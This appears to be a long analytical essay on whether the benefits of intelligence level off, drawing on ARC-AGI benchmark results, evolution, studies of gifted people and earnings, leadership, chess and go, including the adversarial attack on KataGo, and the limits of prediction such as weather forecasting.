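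*How Smart Are Humans?* suggests a more realistic standard, the best that any learner could do with a feasible amount of computation. The paper notes that finding the simplest explanation of some data is very hard even when it is possible. If a computer tries every program in turn, each extra bit of length doubles the work, so a computer a million times as fast can search programs only about 20 bits longer. *How Smart Are Humans?* speculates that the human brain may already be within a modest factor of the best feasible method at most tasks. If so, a better design wouldn't help much, though more hardware still would.

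One reader objected that people are terrible at AI research. A 2000 paper in *Nature* described the advantages of a very simple component for neural networks, which turns negative numbers into zero. The field ignored it for about a decade, then rediscovered it, and by 2015 was using it almost everywhere. The author replied to the reader that this is a poor performance compared with extracting everything the literature contained, but perhaps not compared with what any real mind could manage. Even a very good mind doesn't have time to read everything carefully, so it has to skim and will miss things that look obvious afterwards.

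That is a reasonable defence, but it does little to show that the brain's method of searching is close to the best. Trying every program in turn is the crudest kind of search. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that looks for short programs to explain visual puzzles, using built-in hunches about which ones to try. It solves 13% of the puzzles in one public set, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. Good hunches save a great deal of searching, and nobody knows how much better than ours they could be.

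### Round in some directions

Chollet's own 2019 paper contains some of the best evidence that human intelligence is lopsided. He describes human thinking as highly specialised. People shown a map with a few towns can find nearly the shortest round trip by eye, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a rule that goes to the farthest unvisited town each time. They are also good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse in three, and almost helpless in four. Chollet compares the mind to the human body, which can climb Everest and play basketball but would not survive in most of the universe. He also wrote that we might one day build systems that generalise better than people do.

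In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) also question whether humans are truly general, and argue that AI should specialise. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a direct reply to the March posts, Towell accepts that people are close to optimal at learning from few examples, but only on the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. He bases this on the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two methods do equally well on average across all possible problems.

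The theorem is weaker support than he suggests, because most of the problems it averages over have no pattern and no mind will ever need to solve them. Chollet had made this point in 2019, noting that our universe is itself a specialised environment. The experiments with round trips are better evidence, because both tasks are easy to state and use the same map, yet people are good at only one of them.

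### How much experience do people need?

Chollet's claim is most plausible when we compare children with language models. Researchers estimate that a child hears at most about 7 million words a year, so a 12-year-old has heard fewer than 100 million. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is more than 100,000 times as much language as the child has heard.

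The AI researcher Yann LeCun points out that this leaves out what children see. Each of our two optic nerves has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 115 trillion bytes. That is nearly twice the text used to train Llama 3, which comes to about 60 trillion bytes at four bytes a token.

But children born blind end up speaking about as well as anyone else, so vision can't be what makes up for the missing trillions of words. Most of what we see is also repetitive, since a room looks much the same from one second to the next.

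Children also inherit a brain that evolution has already shaped for learning, an advantage the word count leaves out. Chollet's formula counts this as prior knowledge, so it should lower our score. The human genome holds at most about 750 megabytes, but that is enough for some very good instructions on how to learn. We can't calculate a fair ratio between child and model without knowing how much those instructions help.

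The comparison shows that current language models are far from the optimum at learning language, but not that children are near it. If a child needs 100 million words and a model needs 15 trillion, the best possible learner might need 50 million or 50,000.

### The ARC tests

Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure how well people and machines handle problems they haven't seen before. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced a version made up of small video games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

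The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If a typical successful person finishes a level in 10 moves and a machine takes 20, the machine gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score in July was 7.8%. Scores then rose very fast.

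| Best ARC-AGI-3 scores in 2026 | Standard setup | With the model's reasoning carried over |
|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | – |
| July | 7.8% | – |
| September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | 81.2% | 100% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the September scores, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports December scores of 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. AI systems have nearly solved the older grid puzzles too. Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the private ARC-AGI-2 set, compared with 24% for the previous year's winner, and EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that he won the first ARC Grand Prize for it. Towell's remark that AI systems score well below people on ARC is therefore out of date.

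The 100% score reported for people on ARC-AGI-3 is a group result. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished it. The average tester must therefore have scored below 100%.

The most direct evidence on Chollet's claim is ARC Prize's finding that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of the levels. That couldn't have happened if ordinary people were already learning as efficiently as possible. The machine may still not be far ahead of the best people, because even a player who knows the rules needs a minimum number of moves to finish. The overall score wouldn't show a large lead, because a machine that finished every level in half as many moves as people would score 100%, the same as one that tied with them.

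Chollet could also reply that Astra needed few moves because it had so much prior experience, and his formula divides by all of that experience. The foundation believes that developers' models had already absorbed the earlier versions of ARC, whether or not anybody intended it. The foundation gives models the grid puzzles as numbers instead of colours. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 named the colours that ARC assigns to the numbers, such as green for 3, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC. The private games in the third version are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder but not impossible. Astra's score of 99.9% also cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or $340 a game, and most of the games take a person only a few minutes.

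Machines can now match people at learning a new game in few moves, but only after far more training than any person gets, so by Chollet's definition they may still be much less intelligent than we are. But they have caught up with us in how well they do on a new problem today, which is what matters to someone competing against them.

### Can tools make up the difference?

Chollet's argument also depends on his claim about tools, because otherwise a machine with our learning ability and a much better memory could far outperform us. Towell thinks this claim is the weakest part of the argument. A notebook can store 500 variables, he writes, but a person still has to think about them roughly seven at a time. Seven variables form 21 pairs, while 500 form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three. A pattern that involves many variables may not show up in any group small enough to hold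 in mind. His main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins.

The figure of seven comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, and later estimates are nearer four. People get around the limit partly by packing several items into one. A chess master, for example, sees a familiar arrangement of pieces as a single unit. The master can remember a position from a real game far better than a beginner can, but does little better when the pieces are placed at random. So packing works where we have had practice, which is similar to Towell's complaint about the ball.

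The ARC results happen to test how notes compare with working memory. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it saves, while in the other, the software preserves the model's own reasoning from one move to the next. The same model, at the highest level of effort, scored 62.7% with notes and 98.6% with its reasoning preserved, so notes were a poor substitute for the reasoning itself, at least for a machine.

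Better tools can raise scores a lot, however. Zeng and colleagues built software that makes a model write each game's rules as a working program, test the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% without this software and 95% with it, though the software ran the harder games a second time with more effort and kept the better score. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It reached 76% on a public leaderboard using a freely available model and a single graphics card.

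The foundation found that such gains may not carry over to other games. With software that researchers had built around three of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. People had built much of the cleverness in these cases into the tool. The same goes for people who use computers. Someone using a pencil still does nearly all the thinking, but a program that finds the pattern among 500 variables does the part that its user couldn't. As tools take over more of the thinking, Chollet's claim that people can make up the difference with tools comes closer to the claim that they can do so by using a superintelligence.

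### What evolution can tell us

Evolution might seem to offer independent evidence of a ceiling on intelligence. Intelligence has been extremely useful to our species, so natural selection should have kept increasing it as long as the increase was worthwhile. Yet average human brain size has not risen for at least 100,000 years. Perhaps selection stopped because being slightly cleverer brought almost no benefit.

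But selection stops when the benefits of a bit more brain no longer exceed its drawbacks, and this can happen without diminishing returns. Let *x* be the amount of brain, and suppose that its benefits add 10*x* to fitness and its drawbacks subtract *x*². Each extra unit adds 10 but subtracts about 2*x*, so selection stops at *x* = 5. Suppose instead that the benefits add 50 times the natural logarithm of *x*, which has strongly diminishing returns. An extra unit then adds about 50/*x*, and selection again stops at *x* = 5.

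The two cases look identical until brains need fewer resources. If a brain of any given size needs only a tenth of the resources it did before, the best amount of brain in the first case rises from 5 to 50, and the benefit becomes ten times as large. In the second case, the best amount rises to about 16, and the benefit grows only 1.7-fold. We can't tell which case we are in from where evolution stopped. We need to know what stopped it, and whether machines face the same obstacle.

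Some of the limits on human brains apply only to animals. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. In a five-year-old the share is about two-thirds, and in 2014 Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues found that children's bodies grow most slowly at around the age when their brains use the most energy. Birth also limits brain size, because a newborn's head only just fits through its mother's pelvis, even though its brain is less than a third of its adult size. Some researchers think the length of pregnancy is limited by how much energy the mother can supply, rather than by her pelvis, but neither limit would apply to a computer.

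Nerves are also slow. The fastest carry signals at about 120 metres a second, while light in an optical fibre travels more than a million times as fast. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains, although its chips may do less thinking per watt. Engineers therefore have room to go well beyond the point where evolution stopped. How much they would gain still depends on the shape of the benefit curve, which the argument was supposed to establish.

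Defenders of the steep scale also argue from evolution. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* says people must be about as stupid as a species can be while still taking over the world, because any ancestor clever enough to do it would have done it earlier. This argument has some force. Evolution had no reason to overshoot the level needed for civilisation, so it would be a strange coincidence if that level were also close to the maximum.

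The timing doesn't fit very well, though. People have had brains about the size of ours for some 300,000 years but began farming only in the last 12,000. If they were clever enough for civilisation all along, something else delayed it, such as an unsuitable climate or too little accumulated knowledge. The post's author suggests that our lead over other animals comes mostly from language, a gain that may be available only once, and expects "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". Even if the commenter is right that we are near the minimum intelligence for civilisation, we can't infer from that how high the maximum is.

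Natural selection may also have produced less intelligence than would be useful, because people can copy each other's good ideas. In Henrich's model, a population whose members have ten friends each ends up with the invention almost regardless of how inventive they are. The inventor bears the whole burden of a larger brain, while the neighbours get most of the benefit. Selection can therefore stop increasing inventiveness even when more of it would still be very useful to everyone. A company that builds an inventive AI has different incentives, because it can run a million copies and charge the people who benefit.

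## Do gains shrink at the top of the human range and beyond it?

Many people believe that extra intelligence stops helping above a certain level. Psychologists call this the threshold hypothesis, and its supporters usually put the threshold at an IQ of about 120. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell popularised it in his 2008 book *Outliers*. If the hypothesis is right, the returns to intelligence stop well within the human range, and we should expect a mind far above that range to gain little from its extra intelligence.

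The hypothesis is hard to test because ordinary exams don't distinguish between very able people. If a class of clever 17-year-olds all get nearly every question right, the exam doesn't show which of them could answer harder ones. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, an American project that began in the 1970s, gets around this by giving 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, an exam for university applicants that is hard enough to spread out their scores.

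*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) describes what became of more than 2,300 of these children, all from the top 1% in ability. The researchers split them into quarters by SAT score and looked at their achievements more than 25 years later.

| | General population | Lowest quarter of the top 1% | Highest quarter of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a patent | 1% | 4.8% | 13.2% |
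| Has an income in the top 5% | 5% | 4.8% | 10.5% |

The highest quarter did much better than the lowest on both measures, so there is no sign of a threshold at an IQ of 120, or even at 135, roughly where the top 1% begins. It is less clear whether the gains shrink, because the answer depends on whether they are measured in percentage points or as ratios. The share with a patent rises by 3.8 percentage points from the general population to the lowest quarter and by 8.4 points from the lowest quarter to the highest, but the first increase is nearly fivefold and the second is less than threefold.

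A reader's comment on Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* relays an objection from the writer Erik Hoel. He points out that 95% of the participants in one of the project's studies had skipped a school year or had some other form of acceleration, so their success may owe a lot to special treatment. This is a good reason not to compare them with the general public, but it doesn't easily explain the differences among them unless the highest scorers also got the most help.

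Education can't be the whole explanation. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) studied 1,586 participants, comparing people who had the same level of degree. At each level (bachelor's, master's and doctorate), people with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication.

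The gains may flatten out higher up. Lubinski and Benbow also report on two groups who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematics or verbal reasoning. In the group of 320 people, 15% had patents, and in the group of 259, 9% did. These rates are about the same as in the highest quarter of the top 1%. But this is weak evidence of a plateau, because some of these people qualified through verbal ability, and people who are better with words than numbers tend to write books and articles rather than file patents.

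The project's participants were unusual from the start, but Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021), in *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, studied 48,558 ordinary people from four long-running British and American studies. They compared test scores in youth with later education, work, health and social life, looking for a point at which a higher score stopped helping or began to do harm. They found none. For most outcomes, a straight line fitted well, and allowing it to curve explained only another 0.1% of the variation on average.

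This is strong evidence against a threshold at 120, since about 4,400 people in a sample that size should score above it. But only about 65 should score above 145, and one or two above 160, so the study provides little evidence about the very top. The straight lines explained at most about a quarter of the differences between people, and often far less.

Some researchers have proposed a threshold above which more intelligence adds little or nothing to creativity. Wai and Brown (2021), in *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, found little consistent evidence for one. Several of the studies that reported a threshold were small, and they found it at different levels.

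### Pay at the top

The best evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men took a test of cognitive ability for compulsory military service. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared the scores of 59,000 men with their later wages. Better-paid men had higher scores on average, but only up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, average scores levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay.

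Keuschnigg and colleagues asked how clever highly paid men are, which is a different question from how much the cleverest men earn. Imagine 10,000 men, of whom 100 are in the top 1% for ability and 100 are in the top 1% for pay. Suppose that being in the top 1% for ability gives a man a 10% chance of being a top earner, ten times the average chance. Only ten of the 100 top earners will come from the ablest group. The other 90 will lower the top earners' average ability, even though being in the ablest group greatly improves a man's chance of high pay.

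The Persistent Ruminator blog post *IQ & Income* makes a similar point, but adds that the plateau is still some evidence against large gains from ability above 115. If those gains were large, the average score should keep rising with pay, and in Sweden it didn't.

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found that average ability rises with pay most steeply among the highest earners. The top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation above men with middling pay, who scored half a standard deviation above the lowest-paid 1%. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reprints their summary.

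Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, also looked at how earnings vary with ability, and found that Finnish men with higher scores earned more at every level, with the steepest rise near the top. Percentiles are unequal steps, however. Going from the 98th percentile of ability to the 99th takes about four IQ points, while going from the 50th to the 51st takes less than half a point, so a graph drawn in percentiles can steepen at the top even if each IQ point adds the same amount to earnings. Terviö reports that the curve also steepens when he measures ability in standard deviations.

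He called the difference between Finland and Sweden a mystery. The countries may count business income differently, which would mostly affect high earners, or future high earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously. According to Persistent Ruminator, the Swedish plateau is clearest about ten years into a career and less obvious after 20 years. Two of the three countries show no plateau, and there is no agreed explanation for the difference, so the evidence on pay leans against a plateau but doesn't rule one out. All three studies cover only men.

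The curve has a different shape for other outcomes, so even among people there is no single curve of returns to intelligence. About 7% of Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual puzzles are inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* and later finances found that people of average ability had more debt than those of low or high ability.

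### How far ahead can a commander be?

Yarvin gives his own example of diminishing returns among people. On Gray Mirror, he writes that a commander's IQ should ideally be no more than one standard deviation above that of his subordinates. He says this is well known in military theory, but he doesn't name a source. The psychologist Leta Hollingworth, who studied exceptionally gifted children in the early 20th century, made a similar claim but put the limit at about 30 IQ points, or two standard deviations.

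In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed a model of how such a limit might arise. The model assumes that people accept a leader who is cleverer than they are but can't follow one who is more than a standard deviation ahead of them, and that anyone cleverer than the leader becomes a critic. The leader's influence is then the share of the group who are less clever than the leader but able to follow, minus the share who are cleverer.

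| Leader's lead over the group's average (in standard deviations) | Less clever but able to follow | Cleverer than the leader | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 31% | 7% |
| 1 | 34% | 16% | 18% |
| 1.2 | 31% | 12% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 24% | 7% | 17% |
| 3 | 2% | Under 1% | 2% |

On a bell curve, a leader has the most influence at about 1.2 standard deviations (½ + ln 2) above the average, or about 18 IQ points.

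*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested this on 379 middle managers, mostly at large companies in Europe. About eight colleagues rated each manager, and 171 managers took a 12-minute intelligence test. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell. The researchers didn't test the managers' subordinates, but they assumed an average IQ of about 106 for people in such jobs. The best-rated managers would then be 14 points ahead of their subordinates, close to Yarvin's one standard deviation (15 points).

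The falling part of the curve depends on few people. The managers averaged about 111, so only a dozen or so would have scored above 128. Antonakis and colleagues also fitted a type of curve that has to turn down somewhere if it bends at all. They found a clear decline at 128, but with so few managers above that score, a curve that levelled off might have fitted nearly as well.

More importantly, they measured how good the managers seemed to their colleagues, which may differ from how good the managers were. Antonakis and colleagues stress this difference, and mention that historians' ratings of American presidents correlate at 0.55 with estimates of the presidents' intelligence, although the brightest presidents tended to win election narrowly. Whether a commander wins battles presumably matters more to an army than whether the soldiers find him easy to follow. So Yarvin's figure is about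 right for the popularity of middle managers, but this study doesn't show that it is right for commanders.

The limit also depends on leaders being unable to simplify what they say. If subordinates could follow someone three standard deviations ahead of them, Simonton's formula would put the best lead at 1.7 instead of 1.2. If they could follow anyone, a cleverer leader would always have more influence. Yarvin accepts this, writing that at infinite intelligence the pattern "reverses", because the AI would know not to say anything its listeners couldn't understand. So his example gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to be a bad commander. He argues separately that it could still say only what people can understand, but that argument is about persuasion rather than the shape of this curve.

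### Beyond the human range

We can't extend any of these curves to a superintelligence. The studies of ability cover people with IQs up to perhaps 200, all with the same basic design of brain, and most of the outcomes are rewards that people give to other people. Patent offices, for example, grant patents one at a time to inventors whose working hours and careers are limited. Children grow by about six centimetres a year between the ages of four and ten, in very nearly a straight line, but extending that line would predict a 40-year-old more than three metres tall. Extending a curve can also predict too little, since a slow start can come before rapid growth.

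Games are more useful here because machines have played some of them better than any person for decades. We can measure how far ahead the machines are, and sometimes we know what perfect play looks like.

Noughts and crosses is the simplest case. If both players avoid mistakes, the game is a draw, and any adult can learn to avoid them in an afternoon. A superintelligence could never beat that adult, because the adult already plays as well as the game allows.

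English draughts (checkers) has about 500 billion billion possible positions, so nobody can learn it this way. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta proved that it is also a draw. They had begun in 1989 by working backwards from the end of the game, until they knew the correct result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. They then searched forwards from the start until the lines of play reached these known positions. To prove that a side can draw, you need only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so they could leave out nearly all positions.

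The best human player was already close to this ceiling. Marion Tinsley, an American mathematician, lost fewer than ten games between 1950 and his death in 1995. When he played Schaeffer's program Chinook for the world championship in 1992, he won four games, lost two and drew 33. A perfect player would have gained very little against him. Yarvin's picture of a ceiling just above human ability is therefore accurate for draughts, at least for the best human.

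### Chess

Chess players measure their strength with a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A player with a 400-point Elo lead has an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 1/10), or about 0.91. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

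| Lead in rating points | Expected score per game |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

At the end of 2025, the top-rated human, Magnus Carlsen, was rated about 2840. The best program, Stockfish, was rated about 3650 on a widely used list of chess programs. People and programs earn their ratings against different opponents, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of 800 points would mean that Carlsen could expect to score about one point in 100 games, the equivalent of two draws and 98 losses. An ordinary club player is rated about 1500, so Stockfish's lead over Carlsen is smaller in rating points than Carlsen's lead over the club player.

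That may be partly because the programs are approaching a ceiling of their own. Most experts think that perfectly played chess ends in a draw, though nobody has proved it, and programs draw with each other more and more often. Komodo and Stockfish drew 30 of 48 games in the 2013 final of the main computer championship, and 89 of 100 in the 2015 final. The organisers now start games from positions that favour one side, because the best programs would draw nearly every game from the normal starting position.

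Draws keep the ratings of strong chess programs close together. If a better program wins one game in 50 against Stockfish and draws the rest, it scores 0.51 per game, which the rating formula converts to a lead of only seven rating points. A perfect player might therefore understand chess far more deeply than Stockfish and still have almost the same rating. It could hardly score better against people either, since Stockfish already takes about 99% of the points.

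Handicapping a chess program is one way to test whether there is room for further gains. Versions of the program Leela trained to play without one of their knights have beaten grandmasters in fast games, though a grandmaster would normally expect to win easily with an extra knight. So greater skill adds almost no points in normal games, but it still lets a program overcome larger disadvantages.

Chess therefore has a ceiling, as Yarvin's argument requires, but the best people turned out to be a long way below it.

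### Go

In go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround more territory than their opponent. A weaker player can make the game fair by starting with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. Amateur ranks are roughly one stone apart, and a beginner is more than 30 ranks below a top professional. The number of handicap stones can therefore measure a perfect player's lead.

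Before go programs became strong, professionals commonly guessed that they would need two or three handicap stones against a perfect player, or perhaps four if their lives depended on winning. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, then the strongest human player, and beat him. Today's top professionals probably need two or three stones for an even chance against the best programs.

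The professionals' guesses may have been too low, because programs have already covered most of the gap the professionals estimated between themselves and perfect play, and are still not perfect. But the guesses weren't wildly wrong, since the best programs' lead over the best people, measured in stones, is less than a tenth of the distance from a beginner to a professional.

The same lead looks much larger when measured in wins. In 2017 Google DeepMind gave its program AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5185, about 1,500 points above the best human players of the time. If that rating is accurate, a top professional would win about one game in 5,600. DeepMind based the rating mostly on games between programs, which may exaggerate the lead, but people would still lose almost every game, because a lead of two or three stones is enough for that. Whether machines are far above us at go therefore depends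 on whether we measure the lead in stones or wins.

People have also learned from the programs. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals had played since 1950. The quality of the moves had hardly changed for decades, then improved noticeably after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Professionals had studied go full-time for centuries without finding better moves that were within their reach. A long plateau in human performance is therefore poor evidence that people have reached the limit of human ability, let alone the limit of what is possible.

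### How amateurs beat superhuman programs

A program can be far better than any professional and still lose to an amateur who knows its weakness. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat KataGo, one of the strongest go programs. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the new program at ordinary go.

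The attack relies on the rule that a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker lets KataGo form a large ring around some of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until KataGo can no longer save it. Most human players would see the danger many moves earlier.

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the method and in early 2023 used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo. The method also worked to some extent against other leading programs.

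Defending against the attack has proved difficult. KataGo's developers added examples of it to the program's training, and in 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others: repeatedly training an attacker and then training KataGo against it, and building the program around a different kind of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

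This result is evidence against expecting a machine's average performance to hold in every situation. KataGo's rating is accurate against opponents who play in the usual way, but it doesn't measure how badly KataGo can play against someone determined to exploit its weaknesses. People have blind spots too, but nobody has been able to look for Lee Sedol's by playing millions of games against a frozen copy of him, as Wang and colleagues could with KataGo. Pelrine would probably never have found the method without that search, so the result gives people less hope against a machine that they can't copy and study.

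### Why some games leave more room than others

The best human players seem to be further from perfect play in games with more possible positions. Noughts and crosses has a few thousand positions, and people can play it perfectly. Draughts has about 5 × 10²⁰, and the champion Marion Tinsley came close to perfect play. Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ and go about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰, and programs beat every human player at both.

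But a game's size matters less than whether there is a short rule for winning it, as nim shows. Two players face several heaps of counters and take turns removing as many as they like from any one heap. Whoever takes the last counter wins. With ten heaps of up to a trillion counters each, nim has about 10¹²⁰ positions, vastly more than chess. Yet anyone can play it perfectly by following a short rule that the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901.

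The winning rule in Nim is to write the size of each heap in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. Suppose the heaps have 3, 5 and 7 counters, which are 011, 101 and 111 in binary. The first two columns each contain two 1s, but the last contains three. Taking one counter from the heap of seven leaves 110, and now every column has two 1s. Any move the opponent makes will leave some column with an odd number of 1s, and the first player can always make every column even again, so the first player wins. Even a superintelligence would lose to someone who starts from a winning position and follows the rule.

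Addition is like nim because a short rule, carrying, works for every sum. Nobody has found such a rule for chess or go, and there may not be one, so a player who can search further or judge positions better keeps gaining. If Yarvin had used go in his analogy, the cat still couldn't have played, but any reader who wasn't unusually good at go would have lost to a free program even with a nine-stone head start.

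## How much can be worked out by thinking alone?

Chess and go players can see the whole board, so playing better only requires thinking better. Outside games, the facts that matter are often hidden, and Yarvin argues that intelligence can't make up for not knowing them. On Gray Mirror he borrows an example from the physicist Richard Feynman, in which the task is to say how long the Emperor of China's nose is when nobody has ever seen it. A very clever AI could study the Emperor's DNA and portraits of his relatives, and might guess better than any person. But Yarvin says the Emperor's doctor, with a pair of calipers, "would beat it every time."

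Suppose men's noses average 50 millimetres in length, with a standard deviation of 4. Someone who knows only this should guess 50, and will typically be about 4 millimetres out. If the DNA and portraits account for half the variance between men, the typical error falls to 2.8 millimetres. To match calipers accurate to half a millimetre, the AI would need evidence that accounts for more than 98% of the variance. If the DNA and portraits don't contain that much, thinking harder about them won't make the AI as accurate as the calipers. The error that remains however well you use the available information is called the irreducible error.

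However, the uncertainty is irreducible only for someone who can't make further observations. A clever AI would send for the doctor, and choosing what to measure also takes intelligence. Someone who asks yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities can find one item among a million with 20 questions, while guessing the items one at a time takes about half a million guesses on average.

Yarvin's other example is weaker. He says that some servers on the internet must be open to attack by a single well-chosen request, and that, as with the nose, infinite intelligence wouldn't be infinitely better at finding them. A commenter on his post cites Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of free software that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. The flaw went unnoticed for about eight years, even though anyone could read the software's code and finding the flaw took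 only more careful thought, with no physical measurements.

Yudkowsky makes one of the boldest claims on the other side in *That Alien Message*, a 2008 story. He writes that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He means only that it would be one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps ranked below Newton's simpler theory. For a falling apple the two theories differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect, so the superintelligence would need other observations to tell which was right. Einstein reached general relativity mostly by thinking about facts that other physicists also had, but astronomers still had to photograph stars during an eclipse in 1919 to test it.

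### How much do the data contain?

We can make Yarvin's argument exact with computational mechanics, a field the physicist James Crutchfield helped found in the 1980s. Let X be what you know and Y what you want to predict. You can measure your uncertainty about Y, written H(Y), in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The irreducible uncertainty, H(Y|X), is what remains after you make the best possible use of X. The predictable information, E, is the amount by which X reduces your uncertainty, so E = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

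The third quantity, C, is the complexity of the best predictor. If we group together all the values of X that lead to the same prediction, C is the average number of bits needed to specify which group X is in. It therefore measures how much the best predictor has to keep track of. The ratio E/C is the predictive efficiency.

For example, suppose someone flips 100 fair coins and then makes a bent coin whose chance of landing heads equals the share of heads among the 100. If 53 landed heads, the bent coin lands heads 53% of the time. You see the 100 flips and have to predict the bent coin. The order of the flips doesn't matter, so you need only the number of heads, and specifying that takes about 4.4 bits.

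The number of heads in 100 flips tells you very little about the bent coin, because it is usually close to 50. If the coin's chance of heads is p, its uncertainty falls short of one bit by about 2.89 × (p − ½)². On average (p − ½)² is 0.0025, so the predictable information is about 0.007 bits and the efficiency is less than 0.2%. If you always bet on whichever side came up more often in the 100 flips, you will be right 54% of the time, and no mind, however intelligent, could do better. Someone who looked at only the first ten flips would be right 51% of the time.

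Suppose instead that the last coin always lands heads if the number of heads was even, and tails if it was odd. The same 100 flips predict it perfectly, and you need to keep track of only one bit. But someone who saw 99 of the flips could predict it no better than someone who saw none. So the same data can be almost useless for one question and fully answer another, and the returns to effort can have completely different shapes.

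One reply to the bent coin is that an intelligent person would say "50%" at once, do nearly as well as anyone can, and work on something else. Low returns on one task don't imply low returns to intelligence overall, unless all the other tasks are similar. A tiny advantage can also add up over many bets. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out how much a gambler with such an advantage should stake each time. Someone who used his method to bet on many of these bent coins at even odds would double their money about every 140 bets.

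The framework also leaves out how hard a pattern is to find. A computer's "random" numbers usually come from a short program and a starting value, so someone who knew both could predict them perfectly, but to everyone else they look like coin flips. So when people stop getting better at predicting something, they can't easily tell whether they have reached the irreducible error or missed the remaining patterns.

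### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

Scientists have studied the limits of prediction most thoroughly in weather forecasting. In 1961 Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, restarted a simple weather simulation from an earlier printout. The computer had stored one value as 0.506127, but the printout gave it as 0.506. The new run followed the old one for a while and then looked nothing like it. The program contained no randomness, so the difference came entirely from the rounding error, which had kept growing. Systems that behave like this are called chaotic, and Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion that chaos could limit what intelligence achieves even if we could collect unlimited data.

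Suppose that errors in a forecast double every day and a half, and that the forecast becomes useless once they are 100 times as large as at the start. It will then be useful for about ten days. Measuring the atmosphere ten times as accurately adds about five days, and another tenfold improvement adds five more. The forecast's useful length grows with the logarithm of the measurements' accuracy, so returns diminish severely but there is no ceiling.

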